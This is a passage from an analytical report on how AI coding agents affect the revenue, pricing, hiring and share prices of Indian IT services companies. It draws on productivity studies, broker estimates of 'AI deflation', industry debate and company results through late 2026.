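The gain was much smaller in old code, which matters for companies that maintain other people's systems. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. A 12% gain would remove about 11% of the hours and, in the invented hourly contract, cut profit from $18 million to about $14 million. This company's oldest code dated only from 2012, so the study is weak evidence about a bank's COBOL programs. The newer code also used more modern programming languages, which may explain part of the difference.

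AI cost more in the study than the example assumes. The company studied set no limit on AI use, and its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month between July 2025 and April 2026. At the April rate, the 700 engineers left on the invented contract would need $7.2 million of AI a year, not $2 million, and profit on the hourly contract would fall to $5.4 million. An outsourcer would probably be more careful. Still, Indian companies gain less than American ones from replacing an hour of work, because they pay lower wages but have to buy the same AI. An engineer in the example costs $36,000 a year, and AI at the April rate would add more than a quarter to that.

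Each reviewer also had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. An outsourcer working for a bank may not be free to reduce human review in this way, since the bank might insist that a person check every change to its payment systems.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that most of the gain disappears before software reaches users. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

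| Measure | Increase with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

They attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. AI can produce code faster, but the code then has to wait for a person. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when neither can replace the other at all, as with left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at 0.25 for AI output and human effort.

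A simplified version of their model has one stage and gives code and human effort equal weight. If C is the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, both equal to 1 before AI, then

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives the powers of −3. If AI raises C by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, and the full model has several stages, but it gives the same general result: faster coding brings a limited gain as long as people's work stays the same.

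For an Indian IT company this is partly good news. Clients pay it to test, review and install software as well as to write it, and those hours are harder to remove. If 30% more releases came from the same number of hours, each release would take about 23% fewer hours, still a large cut but smaller than the 30% in the example. This protection would weaken as agents took over testing and review, and the company in the study by He and colleagues had already given much of its reviewing to AI. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's account of the research, written for MIT's business school, lists smaller teams as the first remedy. Companies that charge for large teams stand to lose most if clients follow that advice.

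The research also gives some reason to doubt that cheaper software will create enough new demand. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen, but their total use had not. The study did not cover software that companies build for their own use, which is most of what Indian IT companies work on. Banks and manufacturers may behave differently, with long lists of systems they would replace if the price fell.

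### The brokers' estimates of AI deflation

Analysts call the fall in what clients pay for the same work "AI deflation". In February they had to estimate it without either study. Nahar reported Motilal Oswal's figures, Mudgill's *Infosys, TCS, TechM* (2026) reported Kotak's, and Rediff's *Jefferies downgrades IT, cuts earnings estimates* (2026) reported Jefferies'. HSBC published its estimate on 9 March, according to *AI Deflation Hits Indian IT, But Strong US Demand Offers Relief* (2026). In the table, "gross" means before clients spend any of the savings on new IT work.

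| Broker and date | Work affected | Estimated loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Motilal Oswal, 5 February | application development, maintenance and testing | 9% to 12% over three to four years |
| Kotak, 20 February | existing services | 16% gross over three years, 2 to 3 points a year off growth |
| Jefferies, about 23 February | mainly application managed services | in the worst case, 3 points a year off growth, or 15% by March 2031 |
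| HSBC, 9 March | the whole sector | 14% to 16% gross |

Motilal Oswal thought that 30% to 40% of the industry's revenue was at risk, and assumed that AI would raise productivity in low-level work by 30% to 50%. Its published range of 9% to 12% for lost revenue uses the lower productivity figure (30% of 30% and 30% of 40%). If productivity rose by 50% and clients received all of the gain, the loss would be 15% to 20%. The broker's summary figure, a 2% cut in annual growth, is also at the low end, since losing 12% over three years would mean about four points a year. The estimate left out installing ERP software, which Palantir said it could speed up.

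Kotak's result depends mostly on what clients do with their savings. Kotak assumed they would spend half on other IT services, such as moving their data to the cloud, which shrinks the 16% loss to 8% over three years, or about 2.7% a year. If clients spend only a quarter that way, the net loss would be 12%, or 4% a year. Kotak said clients' comments so far supported its assumption. But it also saw hardware and software taking a larger share of their budgets, so clients could easily spend their savings on AI instead of on TCS.

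Kotak also expected the leading AI developers to shift their focus from software engineering to fields such as health care and finance within 12 to 18 months. It warned that the loss would be larger if they kept trying to automate programming.

Jefferies was most worried about application managed services: keeping a client's existing programs running, fixing faults and making small changes. This work brings in 22% to 45% of revenue, depending on the company. Jefferies expected clients' spending on it to fall sharply and the companies to shift towards advice and installation. The shift would make revenue less steady, because a client can postpone a new project more easily than it can stop maintaining its payroll system. The companies would also need more experienced staff and fewer graduates.

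The study by He and colleagues suggests that this fear may have been too strong, at least for the tools available up to April 2026, because AI helped least with old code. Maintenance contracts also include work the study did not measure, such as answering users' questions and finding out why a system has stopped, and agents could make faster progress there.

Within six months, HSBC became more pessimistic about the gross loss. In September 2025 it had estimated the fall in contract values at 8% to 10% over three to four years (Dwivedi, 2025, *India's IT services sector to grow 6-7 percent in FY27*). But HSBC's analysts still thought some companies could grow by a mid-single-digit percentage after AI deflation. The companies' American clients were making good profits and could afford to replace old systems and install AI.

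JPMorgan put less weight on deflation. It argued on 14 February that technology departments usually have less money than they need, so they would use AI to get more done with the same budget. According to IANS's *AI won’t kill IT services, will create more work*, it called IT services companies the "plumbers of the tech world" and thought it too simple to assume that AI could produce software fit for a large company and also connect it to everything else. This is a reasonable account of why total spending might hold up, but it doesn't show that the Indian companies would keep their share.

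Pai and Notaria took the opposite view of how clients would behave. They argued that until a company has used AI to gain a clear advantage over its competitors, the safest way for others to profit from AI is to cut costs, including spending on IT services. They did see plenty of work in preparing clients' data and systems. The head of a large Indian IT company had told analysts two or three years earlier that clients spent 25 times as much on such preparation as on generative AI itself, but Pai and Notaria doubted the ratio was still that high.

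Most of the net estimates are between 2% and 4% of revenue a year. ICICI Direct (2026) gave 2% to 3% for traditional services in March. This would have been a minor problem for an industry growing at 10%. But on 27 February, *IT Services* (2026), from the Indian credit-rating agency ICRA, forecast that its sample of companies would grow only 2% to 3% in dollars in the year to March 2026 and 3% to 4% in the following year, FY27. These forecasts already allow for some effect from AI, so subtracting the brokers' figures from them would double-count some of it. Even so, growth this low would leave little room for a worse outcome before revenue started to shrink.

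### Why the shares fell further than the earnings forecasts

Analysts hardly changed their earnings forecasts for the next two years, but they lowered the price-earnings multiples they considered fair. Jefferies cut its earnings estimates by 1% to 4%. Pai and Notaria did not change theirs, but reduced their multiple for TCS by 23%, from 21.7 to 16.8. Jefferies observed in The Week's *AI structurally changing IT biz mix* (2026) that the latest quarterly results had led to higher earnings forecasts for nearly all the companies, while multiples had fallen by up to 27%.

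Kotak estimated that after three years, AI would leave revenue about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. If growth then returned to normal and profit margins held, the companies would be worth roughly 8% less. The Nifty IT index fell 13% between 4 and 12 February alone. Some of this fall had other causes, such as American interest rates, but investors probably also expected the deflation to last longer than three years or to reduce margins too. Kotak thought share prices reflected far more disruption than the evidence supported.

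Jefferies calculated that share prices in late February already implied that TCS, Infosys and HCLTech would grow about three percentage points a year more slowly over the next ten years than over the last ten. In its worst case, deflation would take 15% of revenue by 2031, growth would then stop, and the shares could lose another 30% to 65%. Most of that loss would come from the assumed end of growth after 2031, which no broker could test against the evidence available by February.

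HSBC pointed out that no frequently published data could confirm or contradict the fears about AI, and that neither believers nor sceptics had many real examples. It expected the next important evidence to be the companies' FY27 forecasts, due in April.

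## The argument in India over labour-intensive IT services

Indians were already arguing about the country's IT companies before the April forecasts. On 5 February, the day after Nifty IT's worst fall since 2020, the industry body Nasscom called the fear that Claude Cowork would bypass those companies "misplaced", according to PTI's *AI tools to redefine India's tech services sector Nasscom* (2026). On 16 February the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla predicted that IT services and outsourcing would disappear within five years. Nasscom kept defending the industry into the summer, but by November it thought AI could shrink the traditional markets for software maintenance and call centres.

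### The jobs and exports at stake

Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) put the technology industry's revenue at $315 billion for the year to March 2026 (FY26), up 6.1%. Exports accounted for $246 billion, or 78%.

| Part of the industry | Revenue, FY26 estimate |
|---|---|
| IT services | $149 billion |
| Engineering and research for other companies | $63 billion |
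| Business-process outsourcing | $59 billion |
| Software products | $23 billion |
| Hardware | $21 billion |

Khosla's forecast covers IT services and business-process outsourcing, which together bring in $208 billion, or two thirds of the industry's revenue. The whole industry directly employs 5.95 million people, according to The Pioneer's *India FY26 tech revenues grow 6.1%, says Nasscom*. The United States buys almost 60% of the industry's exports, according to *India's Technology Services* (2026), a roadmap for the sector from the government think tank NITI Aayog. That would be a little under $150 billion a year.

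Nasscom represents more than 3,500 companies, and most of the national figures in this debate come from it. NITI Aayog took its 2024 total of $265 billion from an earlier Nasscom review, so the government's figure is not an independent check on the industry's.

### Khosla's five-year forecast

Khosla co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and now invests in start-ups. In an interview published just before India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (Mattoo, 2026, *AI Summit 2026*), he said he expected AI to be better than most people at most economic tasks within five years. AI workers would start as junior assistants to human professionals and then do the whole job. Services such as accounting would become very cheap, and nobody would need to hire an Indian company to supply the people. He had made the same forecast to a group of Indian founders in California before the February selling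 (Kannan, *'AI will replace India's IT & BPO roles in five years'*), so Cowork cannot have prompted it.

Khosla thought India could become the world's largest exporter of AI-based goods and services in about 15 years if it stopped educating young people for jobs that AI would do better. He has a financial interest in Indian AI, and mentioned that his firm backs Sarvam, a company building an Indian AI model.

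Khosla's argument is weakest on timing. He expects AI to overtake most workers within five years and clients to stop using outsourcers in the same period, so companies would have to replace their suppliers almost as soon as the technology was ready. Khosla himself said that some countries, such as Germany, would slow AI down. His forecast is also far worse than anything the brokers expected. Losing 90% of its revenue in five years would mean the industry shrinking by about 37% a year, while most brokers' net estimates in February were a loss of 2% to 4% a year.

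Ashok Soota, who founded the Indian IT company Happiest Minds, answered Khosla on 19 February. He described IT services as a "trusted bridge" between advanced AI and what companies need, according to FinTech BizNews' *Will IT Services & BPO Roles Vanish In 5 Years?* (2026). That is a decent reply to the claim that the work will vanish. But in the full text of his reply, in Dataquest's *Ashok Soota rebuts Vinod Khosla's claim on IT services and BPO roles*, Soota summarised Khosla as expecting "AI-native services" to replace traditional outsourcing by 2030. His reply is weaker against that prediction, because clients might well need a bridge but buy it from a new company with 200 engineers.

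Rohit Tandon, who leads an AI practice at the consultancy Deloitte in the United States, made roughly this argument in October. He said in an interview for Business Standard's *India's IT giants face identity crisis as AI disrupts traditional biz model* (2026) that nobody could expect the big Indian IT companies "in their current shape and form" to lead the change. They had competed on low cost, and he expected younger companies with no past to protect to compete on new ideas. His evidence was that OpenAI and Anthropic had started the AI boom, rather than Microsoft, Oracle or SAP.

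The comparison is less damaging than it sounds. Indian IT companies did not invent SAP's software, but they have earned a great deal from installing it, and Deloitte competes with them for that work. Tandon is more convincing on what the companies are used to doing. Software products bring in only 7% of the industry's revenue, and NITI Aayog puts India's share of the world market for online software at 1% to 3%, "despite the success story in services". NITI Aayog also wants IT companies to raise research spending to 1% or 2% of revenue, which is low for companies that hope to make their money from inventions.

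The investor G Chokkalingam took a milder view than either man. He thought the sector's years of creating wealth were over, and told Rediff that the shares could at best protect their owners against a falling rupee. The companies earn mostly foreign currency and pay most of their wages in rupees, so a weaker rupee raises their profits even when they stop growing.

### Old systems and the people who understand them

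Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, gave the fullest defence of the industry at an investor day on 17 February, in a talk whose transcript the company filed with the stock exchanges (Infosys, 2026). He began by saying that large companies had added new computer systems for 60 or 70 years without removing the old ones, so mainframes from the 1960s still run beside minicomputers from the 1980s. Often nobody has written down how the parts depend on each other. Nilekani had heard of companies that keep engineers aged 70 or 75 on contract because nobody else can fix certain systems in a crisis.

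He thought most talk about AI and productivity ignored all this. In his view, anyone can give a child an AI tool and get a million lines of new code, but changing an old bank's systems is much harder. In a later study by He and colleagues, AI raised developers' output far less in old code than in new, which gives his view some support.

Nilekani concluded that AI was well ahead of companies' ability to use it, which he called the "deployment gap", and that a better model would therefore change little. To close the gap, a company has to clean up its data, retrain its staff and change how its departments work together. He compared AI with self-driving cars, which had reached only a few American cities 20 years after the first big competition for them, and joked that they would get to Bengaluru in 2047.

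A client's slowness to change protects an outsourcer from losing the whole contract, but does much less to protect the hours it bills. Infosys's own engineers can use Claude Code on a client's systems without the client reorganising anything, and the client can ask for a lower price as soon as it learns that they do. A coding agent reduces the bill even if it does only a third of the work, whereas a self-driving car doesn't replace a driver until it can drive without one.

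Nilekani also expected a lot of new work. He said large companies spend 60% to 80% of their IT budgets on maintaining existing systems, and want to cut that to 30% or 40% and spend the rest on new ones. He said AI had finally made it possible to replace old systems quickly and cheaply enough. This would be a huge opportunity, but it also means clients want to halve their spending on maintenance, which Indian companies sell.

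Suppose a client spends $70 million of its $100 million IT budget on maintenance and the other $30 million on new systems. An Indian company gets half of the maintenance and a third of the new work, or $45 million. The client then cuts maintenance to $35 million and raises spending on new systems to $65 million. If the Indian company keeps the same share of each, its revenue from the client drops to about $39 million, although the client is spending as much as before. It would have to win 42% of the new work, up from 33%, to get back to $45 million.

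Nilekani expected clients to build more of their own software because AI had made it so simple, and said that "it is going to be us only who will build it for them." This is the least convincing part of the speech, because clients could give that work to their own engineers instead of to Infosys. Many multinationals already have engineering offices in India, known as global capability centres, which Nasscom counted among the industry's main sources of growth in FY26.

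He conceded that some companies would manage the change better than others. He thought the risk lay in execution, and that investors should ask whether each company had a plan and could carry it out quickly.

### What the other chief executives expected

Three chief executives defended the industry at the summit (Das, 2026, *TCS CEO & MD K Krithivasan sees no major shrinkage of jobs*). K Krithivasan of TCS said that language models would not eventually generate all the code and put the engineers out of work, because clients' systems were too complex. Salil Parekh of Infosys saw a $300 billion opportunity in AI services. C Vijayakumar of HCLTech said his company built the software that let large businesses use what language models can do.

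Infosys (2026) took Parekh's number from a report by Nasscom and the consultancy McKinsey, which estimated $300 billion to $400 billion of additional AI services by 2030. It is the size of a market that Infosys hopes to tap, not a forecast of its sales. Nasscom put the Indian industry's AI revenue in FY26 at $10 billion to $12 billion, at most 4% of that market. Mudgill (2026), in *Infosys AI Day 2026*, pointed out that Infosys's managers had estimated the opportunity but not the revenue that AI would take away.

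Vijayakumar expected AI to take 2% to 3% off the industry's revenue, mainly in traditional application development, but thought new work could more than make up for it, according to Ismail's *AI will reshape IT services, but margins and growth can improve*, an article on HCLTech's own website. His figure was close to the brokers' net estimates, which makes it more useful than the comments of executives who spoke only of opportunity. It may have been a little low, since by the start of December the broker Nomura put the drag on revenue at 3% to 4% for FY27, though it thought the pressure could begin to ease within two or three quarters, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026).

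His figures for the new work are less precise. Das reported that he expected almost $200 billion of services work from building data centres and related systems, while HCLTech's own article gives at least $100 billion. In an interview for Rediff's *Investor Concerns About IT Stocks Are 'Overblown'* (2026), he called the transition painful but said the industry would reinvent itself.

In February, Nasscom argued that big companies were unlikely to adopt AI as an "out-of-the-box" product and would need people who knew their industry. In June it still expected AI to strengthen the IT services sector's role, according to IANS's *AI to expand, not reduce role of India's IT services sector* (2026). About a quarter of technology services companies had moved AI projects from trials into regular use.

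Nasscom's research report in November was more mixed, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026). It found that revenue was under pressure in services where AI mainly automated existing tasks, such as software maintenance, infrastructure management and call centres. AI was also narrowing India's labour-cost advantage, and some clients were taking work back in-house. Nasscom expected a "reset" of 12 to 18 months with only moderate growth.

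Nasscom still expected other markets to grow, because falling costs would bring in many smaller customers and make it worthwhile for more large companies to replace old systems. A small wholesaler that would probably keep using spreadsheets if a custom stock-control system cost $200,000 might order one at $60,000. Gaining these smaller customers is a real possibility, but an industry that grew by placing hundreds of engineers with one bank would have to learn to sell small jobs to thousands of customers, at prices that cover the cost of finding them and leave a profit.

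Systematix, the broker whose analyst Ambrish Shah had warned in February about smaller vendor teams, reached a similar position. It expected lasting demand for help with AI and data but continued pressure on labour-based delivery, according to webindia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (2026). So by the end of the year the industry and its more moderate critics agreed that some of the old work would go, but still disagreed about how soon new work would replace it and how many people the new work would need.

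### Fewer openings for graduates

An IT company can stay healthy through these changes and still need few new graduates. Vijayakumar told investors in 2025 that HCLTech's productivity gains had "released" a good number of people, not all of whom were easy to place elsewhere because automation was also taking over entry-level tasks. Zerodha added that the big Indian IT companies together employ two million people, so even a small percentage in that position would be a lot of people. Infosys, however, added about 13,000 people in the first three quarters of FY26.

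Employment across the whole industry was still rising, with companies adding 135,000 jobs in FY26, up from 133,000 the year before. Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, acknowledged that jobs were growing more slowly than revenue, at 2.3% against 6.1%, but was satisfied that the industry was still adding jobs.

The industry had about 19,000 employees for each billion dollars of revenue in FY26, but it added only about 7,500 for each extra billion. Higher prices and a shift towards better-paid work would explain some of the difference even without AI. The industry total also includes the multinationals' own offices, so it can rise even if TCS and its rivals don't grow.

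A slowdown affects graduates most, because a company can cut recruitment without dismissing staff. A hypothetical company with 100,000 engineers, of whom 12,000 leave each year, must recruit 14,000 to grow by 2%. If it stops growing and AI lets it leave half of the departures unfilled, it recruits only 6,000. Its workforce shrinks by 6%, but recruitment falls by 57%. The fall in recruitment matters more to an engineering college whose students expect jobs at such companies.

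Employers mostly replied that the jobs were changing. Krithivasan did not expect a "significant shrinkage" in software engineering jobs. He thought engineers would spend less time writing code and more time giving AI context or working on security. Rajesh Varrier, the chairman of Cognizant India, made the same case for new graduates in Business Today's *Freshers are not disappearing, their jobs are changing* (2026). But Nasscom acknowledged in its November report that automating routine code analysis and testing was affecting entry-level maintenance roles.

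Nilekani's example of the elderly engineers suggests a reason for companies to keep hiring graduates even if AI can do their work. Somebody will have to understand the systems in 2050, and people mostly learn them by spending years on small repairs. He also wanted Infosys's trainees to learn to work without AI tools first, so that they would know what the tools were doing. But a company that paid for this training could lose the engineer to a competitor, so a company under pressure on price might well leave the training to others.

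### The government's target for 2035

NITI Aayog, the government's planning body, sided with the industry. It published its roadmap in the same month as the sell-off, with a foreword by its chief executive, B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, who wrote that the challenge was "not one of displacement, but of transition". The agreement is not surprising, because the expert council behind the roadmap included the heads of Tech Mahindra, Genpact and two other technology companies, as well as a senior vice president of Nasscom. The roadmap's advice does not bind ministers.

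It estimates that the sector would need revenue of $750 billion to $850 billion in 2035 to keep its share of the economy at 7% or 8%. That means growing by 10% or 11% a year from 2024, while NITI Aayog's outlook was for annual growth of 5% to 7%.

| Part of the 2035 target | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Revenue in 2024 | $265 billion |
| Growth in existing kinds of work | $150 billion to $180 billion |
| New markets, including AI agents and software products | $100 billion to $120 billion |
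| Remaining gap | $250 billion to $300 billion |

Even if the companies succeeded in every new market that NITI Aayog recommended, they would still fall about a third short of the target. The largest of these markets is AI agents, worth $40 billion to $50 billion by 2035. More than half of that would come from agents that do clients' internal office work, such as extracting clauses from legal documents. Indian companies would be selling something very similar to the plugin that Anthropic gave to every paying Claude user in January.

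The roadmap proposes a national AI talent mission to prepare workers for new roles. NITI Aayog noted that the shortage of people with advanced AI skills was widening despite several earlier retraining efforts. The roadmap also proposes a single online system for company permits, because a foreign firm setting up an office may have to deal with central, state and city authorities separately and wait months.

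NITI Aayog had also looked at employment before the selling, in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), prepared with BCG and Nasscom. One foreword's response to the fear of job losses is that people who know how to use AI will take over the jobs, and that AI will create others nobody has heard of yet. This may be true of total employment, but some workers, such as testers, would still lose their jobs to colleagues who know how to use AI.

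In November Nasscom asked the government to fund a three-year scheme in the 2027-28 national budget to help technology companies develop AI products and retrain staff, according to Business Standard's *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme, ESOP tax relief in Budget 2027* (2026). Training would include supervised work on real projects, giving graduates some of the experience that routine coding used to provide. Smaller companies had the most trouble paying for AI development and freeing staff from current projects to retrain, so Nasscom proposed shared technical facilities for them.

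Nasscom also asked for a change to an existing tax incentive for employers that add staff. The incentive covers only workers paid up to 25,000 rupees a month, and Nasscom wanted to raise the ceiling to 100,000 rupees to include entry-level technology jobs. But if AI has taken over routine testing, making graduates slightly cheaper to employ will not lead a company to hire more testers.

### Outcome pricing, products, smaller teams and partnerships

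Both the executives and the government wanted companies to charge for results instead of hours. Vijayakumar said that more than half of HCLTech's business already used "some form of" outcome-based pricing. He expected this pricing to raise profit margins but accepted that it carried slightly more risk.

"Slightly" may be optimistic. If an insurer pays an IT company to lower its cost per claim, a bad storm season with complicated claims could wipe out the saving through no fault of the IT company. The insurer's own staff could also delay the project by withholding data. The two sides then have to argue about what the cost would otherwise have been, a dispute they avoid when the insurer pays for 1,000 hours of work.

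A second proposal was for the companies to own more of what they sell. HCLTech expected about $600 million a year from what it calls advanced AI, meaning its own platforms and AI-based products. Vijayakumar said this revenue was growing by about 20% a quarter and could reach $2.5 billion to $3 billion. That would take about two years at the same pace, though few businesses grow that fast for that long.

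NITI Aayog's research target of 1% to 2% of revenue would be small by the standards of AI developers. Across the $149 billion IT services industry, it comes to $1.5 billion to $3 billion a year, spread over many companies. That could pay for specialised tools and small models for banking or telecoms, which is the roadmap's aim. NITI Aayog also observed that the industry's staff knew more about delivering services than about developing a product over many years. Nilekani's speech contains another objection, though he did not intend it as one. If AI makes software so easy to build that clients stop buying it, this is a bad time for Indian companies to start selling software products.

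The companies could also use AI to do the same work with fewer people. TCS told its employees to do this even where it would reduce short-term billing, according to Outlook Business' *TCS pushes employees to automate their own work amid AI-led Saaspocalypse fears*. NITI Aayog wanted companies to aim for efficiency gains of 70% or more.

If that means 70% fewer hours, a company that bills by the hour would need more than three times as much work to keep its revenue. If it means each engineer does 70% more, the company would need 1.7 times as much. Either way, many employees would have to move to new work, and the industry's training figures are weak evidence of whether they can. Nasscom counted more than two million people with AI training in February. Its estimate of those with advanced skills fell from 200,000 to 300,000 in February to between 100,000 and 200,000 in June, so the two estimates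 may not measure the same thing.

Finally, Indian IT companies formed partnerships with the AI developers themselves. In February, Infosys agreed with Anthropic to combine Claude and Claude Code with Topaz, its own set of AI services. The two companies planned to build agents for telecoms first, and then for finance, manufacturing and software development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that regulated industries required expertise in the field and that Infosys had it. His statement supported Nilekani's argument, and it came from the company whose plugins had helped to start the selling.

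HCLTech already had a partnership with OpenAI and was considering one with Anthropic. Vijayakumar compared these deals with the rise of cloud computing, when IT companies earned money by moving clients' systems onto machines rented from the large cloud companies. Tandon suggested that clients would need this kind of help again, because somebody has to work out which AI model to use where, and Anthropic is not a neutral adviser on that. Three models might all be able to do a job, he said, but one might answer in three seconds and another in 30 seconds at a third of the price.

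But the cloud companies rented out computers, and Indian engineers still had to move clients' systems onto them. Claude Code can do part of the engineers' job. The Infosys agreement covers writing and testing software and modernising old systems, which is some of the work that Infosys bills for. Anthropic also described Infosys as "one of the first partners" in its Indian expansion. If TCS, Accenture and Cognizant can all offer Claude too, Infosys will not win many contracts by having it, although it might lose some without it. The service ventures that Anthropic and OpenAI set up in May also compete for the installation work that these partnerships were supposed to bring.

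## What happened to Indian IT revenue, prices, jobs and shares by December 2026

HSBC had expected the companies' April forecasts for FY27 to be the next important evidence of AI's effect on Indian IT. Infosys forecast revenue growth of 1.5% to 3.5%, after 3.1% in FY26 (*Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%*, 2026). In July it lowered the top of the range to 3%. The whole range was then below FY26's growth, though still far from the disappearance Khosla had predicted.

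### Revenue and profit margins

Revenue at the two largest companies, TCS (2026) and Infosys (2026), grew slowly in the first quarter of FY27 when both periods' revenue is converted at the same exchange rates (constant currency).

| April to June 2026 | TCS | Infosys |
|---|---|---|
| Growth on the previous quarter | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Growth on a year earlier | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Operating margin | 24.0% | 21.1% |
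| Operating margin a year earlier | 24.5% | 20.8% |
| New contracts | $9.5 billion | $3.6 billion, large deals only |
| Employees | 593,798 | more than 325,000 |

All of TCS's growth on the previous quarter came from India, where its revenue rose 7.6%. India brings in only 6% of the company's revenue, but that rise added almost half a percentage point, slightly more than the company's total growth of 0.4%. Over the full year, revenue outside India grew about 2%. North American clients, who provide almost half of TCS's revenue, spent 2% more than a year earlier but 0.4% less than in the previous quarter.

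Infosys's revenue fell 1.3% in the quarter to March, and the 1% rise in the next quarter did not quite make up the loss. Some of that growth may have come from acquisitions, since Infosys's goodwill and other intangible assets rose by $466 million in three months, which usually happens when a company buys other businesses. The news agency ANI's *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026) describes acquisitions as a common response to slow growth that quarter, with Wipro, Tech Mahindra and LTIMindtree making the most deals.

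Other large Indian IT companies mostly did worse. The median company grew about 0.35% on the previous quarter, and its operating margin was about 16.3%. ANI attributed the weak growth to pressure on prices from AI and to the conflict in the Middle East, so AI was probably only part of the cause.

A weaker rupee should have raised margins, but pay rises and price competition pushed them down. TCS's margin fell from 25.3% in the March quarter to 24.0% in the June quarter, when annual pay rises took effect. If an IT company used AI to do fixed-price work in fewer hours and kept the savings, its margin would rise sharply. Neither TCS nor Infosys reported such a rise, so they were probably passing most of the savings on to clients or spending them on wages and new technology.

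The September quarter was similar. TCS's revenue rose 0.2% to $7.642 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026). Infosys's revenue was $5.145 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nifty AI Catalysts Fell 3.79% in October 2026* (2026). That was 1.2% more than in the June quarter. Both growth rates are in dollars, so exchange rates affected them somewhat. If Infosys's quarterly revenue stays at the September level for the rest of FY27, its annual revenue will grow about 1.8% in dollars, near the bottom of the range the company forecast in July.

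New contracts gave little reason to expect either a collapse or a quick recovery. In the June quarter TCS signed contracts worth 25% more than it billed, including one of $800 million with the Swedish bearings maker SKF. But new contracts often replace old ones, and renewals of existing work made up 39% of the value of Infosys' large deals. Infosys signed $4.8 billion of large deals in the last quarter before the February selling, according to Infosys' *Strong Q3 Performance* (2026), then $3.2 billion in the March quarter and $3.6 billion in the June quarter. One or two very large contracts can explain differences of that size.

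### How the rupee flatters the results

The same companies seem to be growing faster in rupees than in dollars because the rupee has fallen, so each dollar they earn now converts into more rupees. Business Standard's *TCS Q2 results* (2026) reported that TCS's revenue for the September quarter rose 11.2% from a year earlier, to 731.9 billion rupees. In dollars, that revenue was only 3% above the June quarter of 2025, five quarters earlier, so most of the 11.2% came from the fall in the rupee.

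Profit figures also need converting to dollars. TCS's net profit rose 7.6% to 138.8 billion rupees, according to *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). At the exchange rate implied by TCS's revenue, that is about $1.45 billion, slightly less than the $1.49 billion it earned in the June quarter of 2025. Infosys's earnings per share in the June quarter rose 14.9% in rupees and 3.7% in dollars.

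The extra rupees from the weaker currency benefit Indian shareholders and help to pay Indian wages. But they don't show whether clients are buying more, and the rupee has to keep falling to produce the same effect every year. The rating agency Crisil expected a 5% to 7% fall in the rupee to support revenue and profit in FY27 and the benefit to fade in FY28, according to Prokerala's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026). It also expected slow growth in both years, after four years of slowdown.

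### Headcount and hiring

TCS made its largest recent job cut before the February selling. Its headcount fell by about 20,000 in the quarter to September 2025, about four months before Anthropic released Cowork (The Week, *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins*, 2025). A year later its workforce was growing again, from 593,798 in June 2026 to 598,056 in September (Prokerala, *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore*, 2026). Headcount rose 0.7% that quarter, while revenue in dollars rose 0.2%. If AI were already letting TCS do the same work with fewer people, headcount should have grown more slowly than revenue. One quarter is weak evidence, though, because TCS may have hired ahead of work it had just won.

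Infosys added 5,043 people in the last quarter of 2025. It gave the same rounded total, more than 325,000, in both April and July, so its workforce probably didn't change much over those months.

A company can change whom it hires without changing its headcount. At TCS, 13.3% of IT services staff left in the year to September. If that rate applied to the whole workforce, about 80,000 people left, and TCS had to hire roughly as many to stay the same size. It could replace some of them with experienced engineers who know how to supervise AI agents, leaving fewer openings for new engineering graduates. Vacancies also fall when fewer people resign. The rate had been 13.6% in June, and on the same assumption the drop means about 1,800 fewer vacancies a year.

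Crisil's July report also found that hiring remained muted as companies protected their margins and sought productivity gains from automation and AI skills, according to *India IT Sector Growth Muted Over AI Disruptions* (2026). That fits the warning about graduates better than it fits the fear of mass layoffs.

TCS agreed to give 50,000 employees Claude and to set up a business unit around its partnership with Anthropic. Being able to offer clients Claude no longer gave Infosys an advantage over TCS. Infosys planned to provide coding agents to more than 100,000 engineers.

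### What counts as AI revenue

Executives liked their AI revenue figures best. TCS reported annualized AI revenue of $3.1 billion for the September quarter, up from $2.6 billion for the June quarter. The September figure is the quarter's AI revenue, about $775 million, multiplied by four. Infosys's AI revenue grew 29% in the quarter, and its share of total revenue rose from 8.2% to 10.5%.

No accounting standard defines AI revenue, so each company decides what to include. If a bank pays for an agent that answers customers' questions about mortgages, the whole project is AI work by any definition. It is harder to classify the revenue when an IT company has maintained a client's servers for ten years and now uses agents to find faults.

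Infosys renewed its contract to run Mercedes-Benz's data centres and cloud systems, and will add AI agents across them. TCS's contract with SKF also combines AI with ordinary management of the manufacturer's infrastructure, applications, data and networks. An IT company could count all of such a contract as AI revenue, only the part that pays for agents, or none of it.

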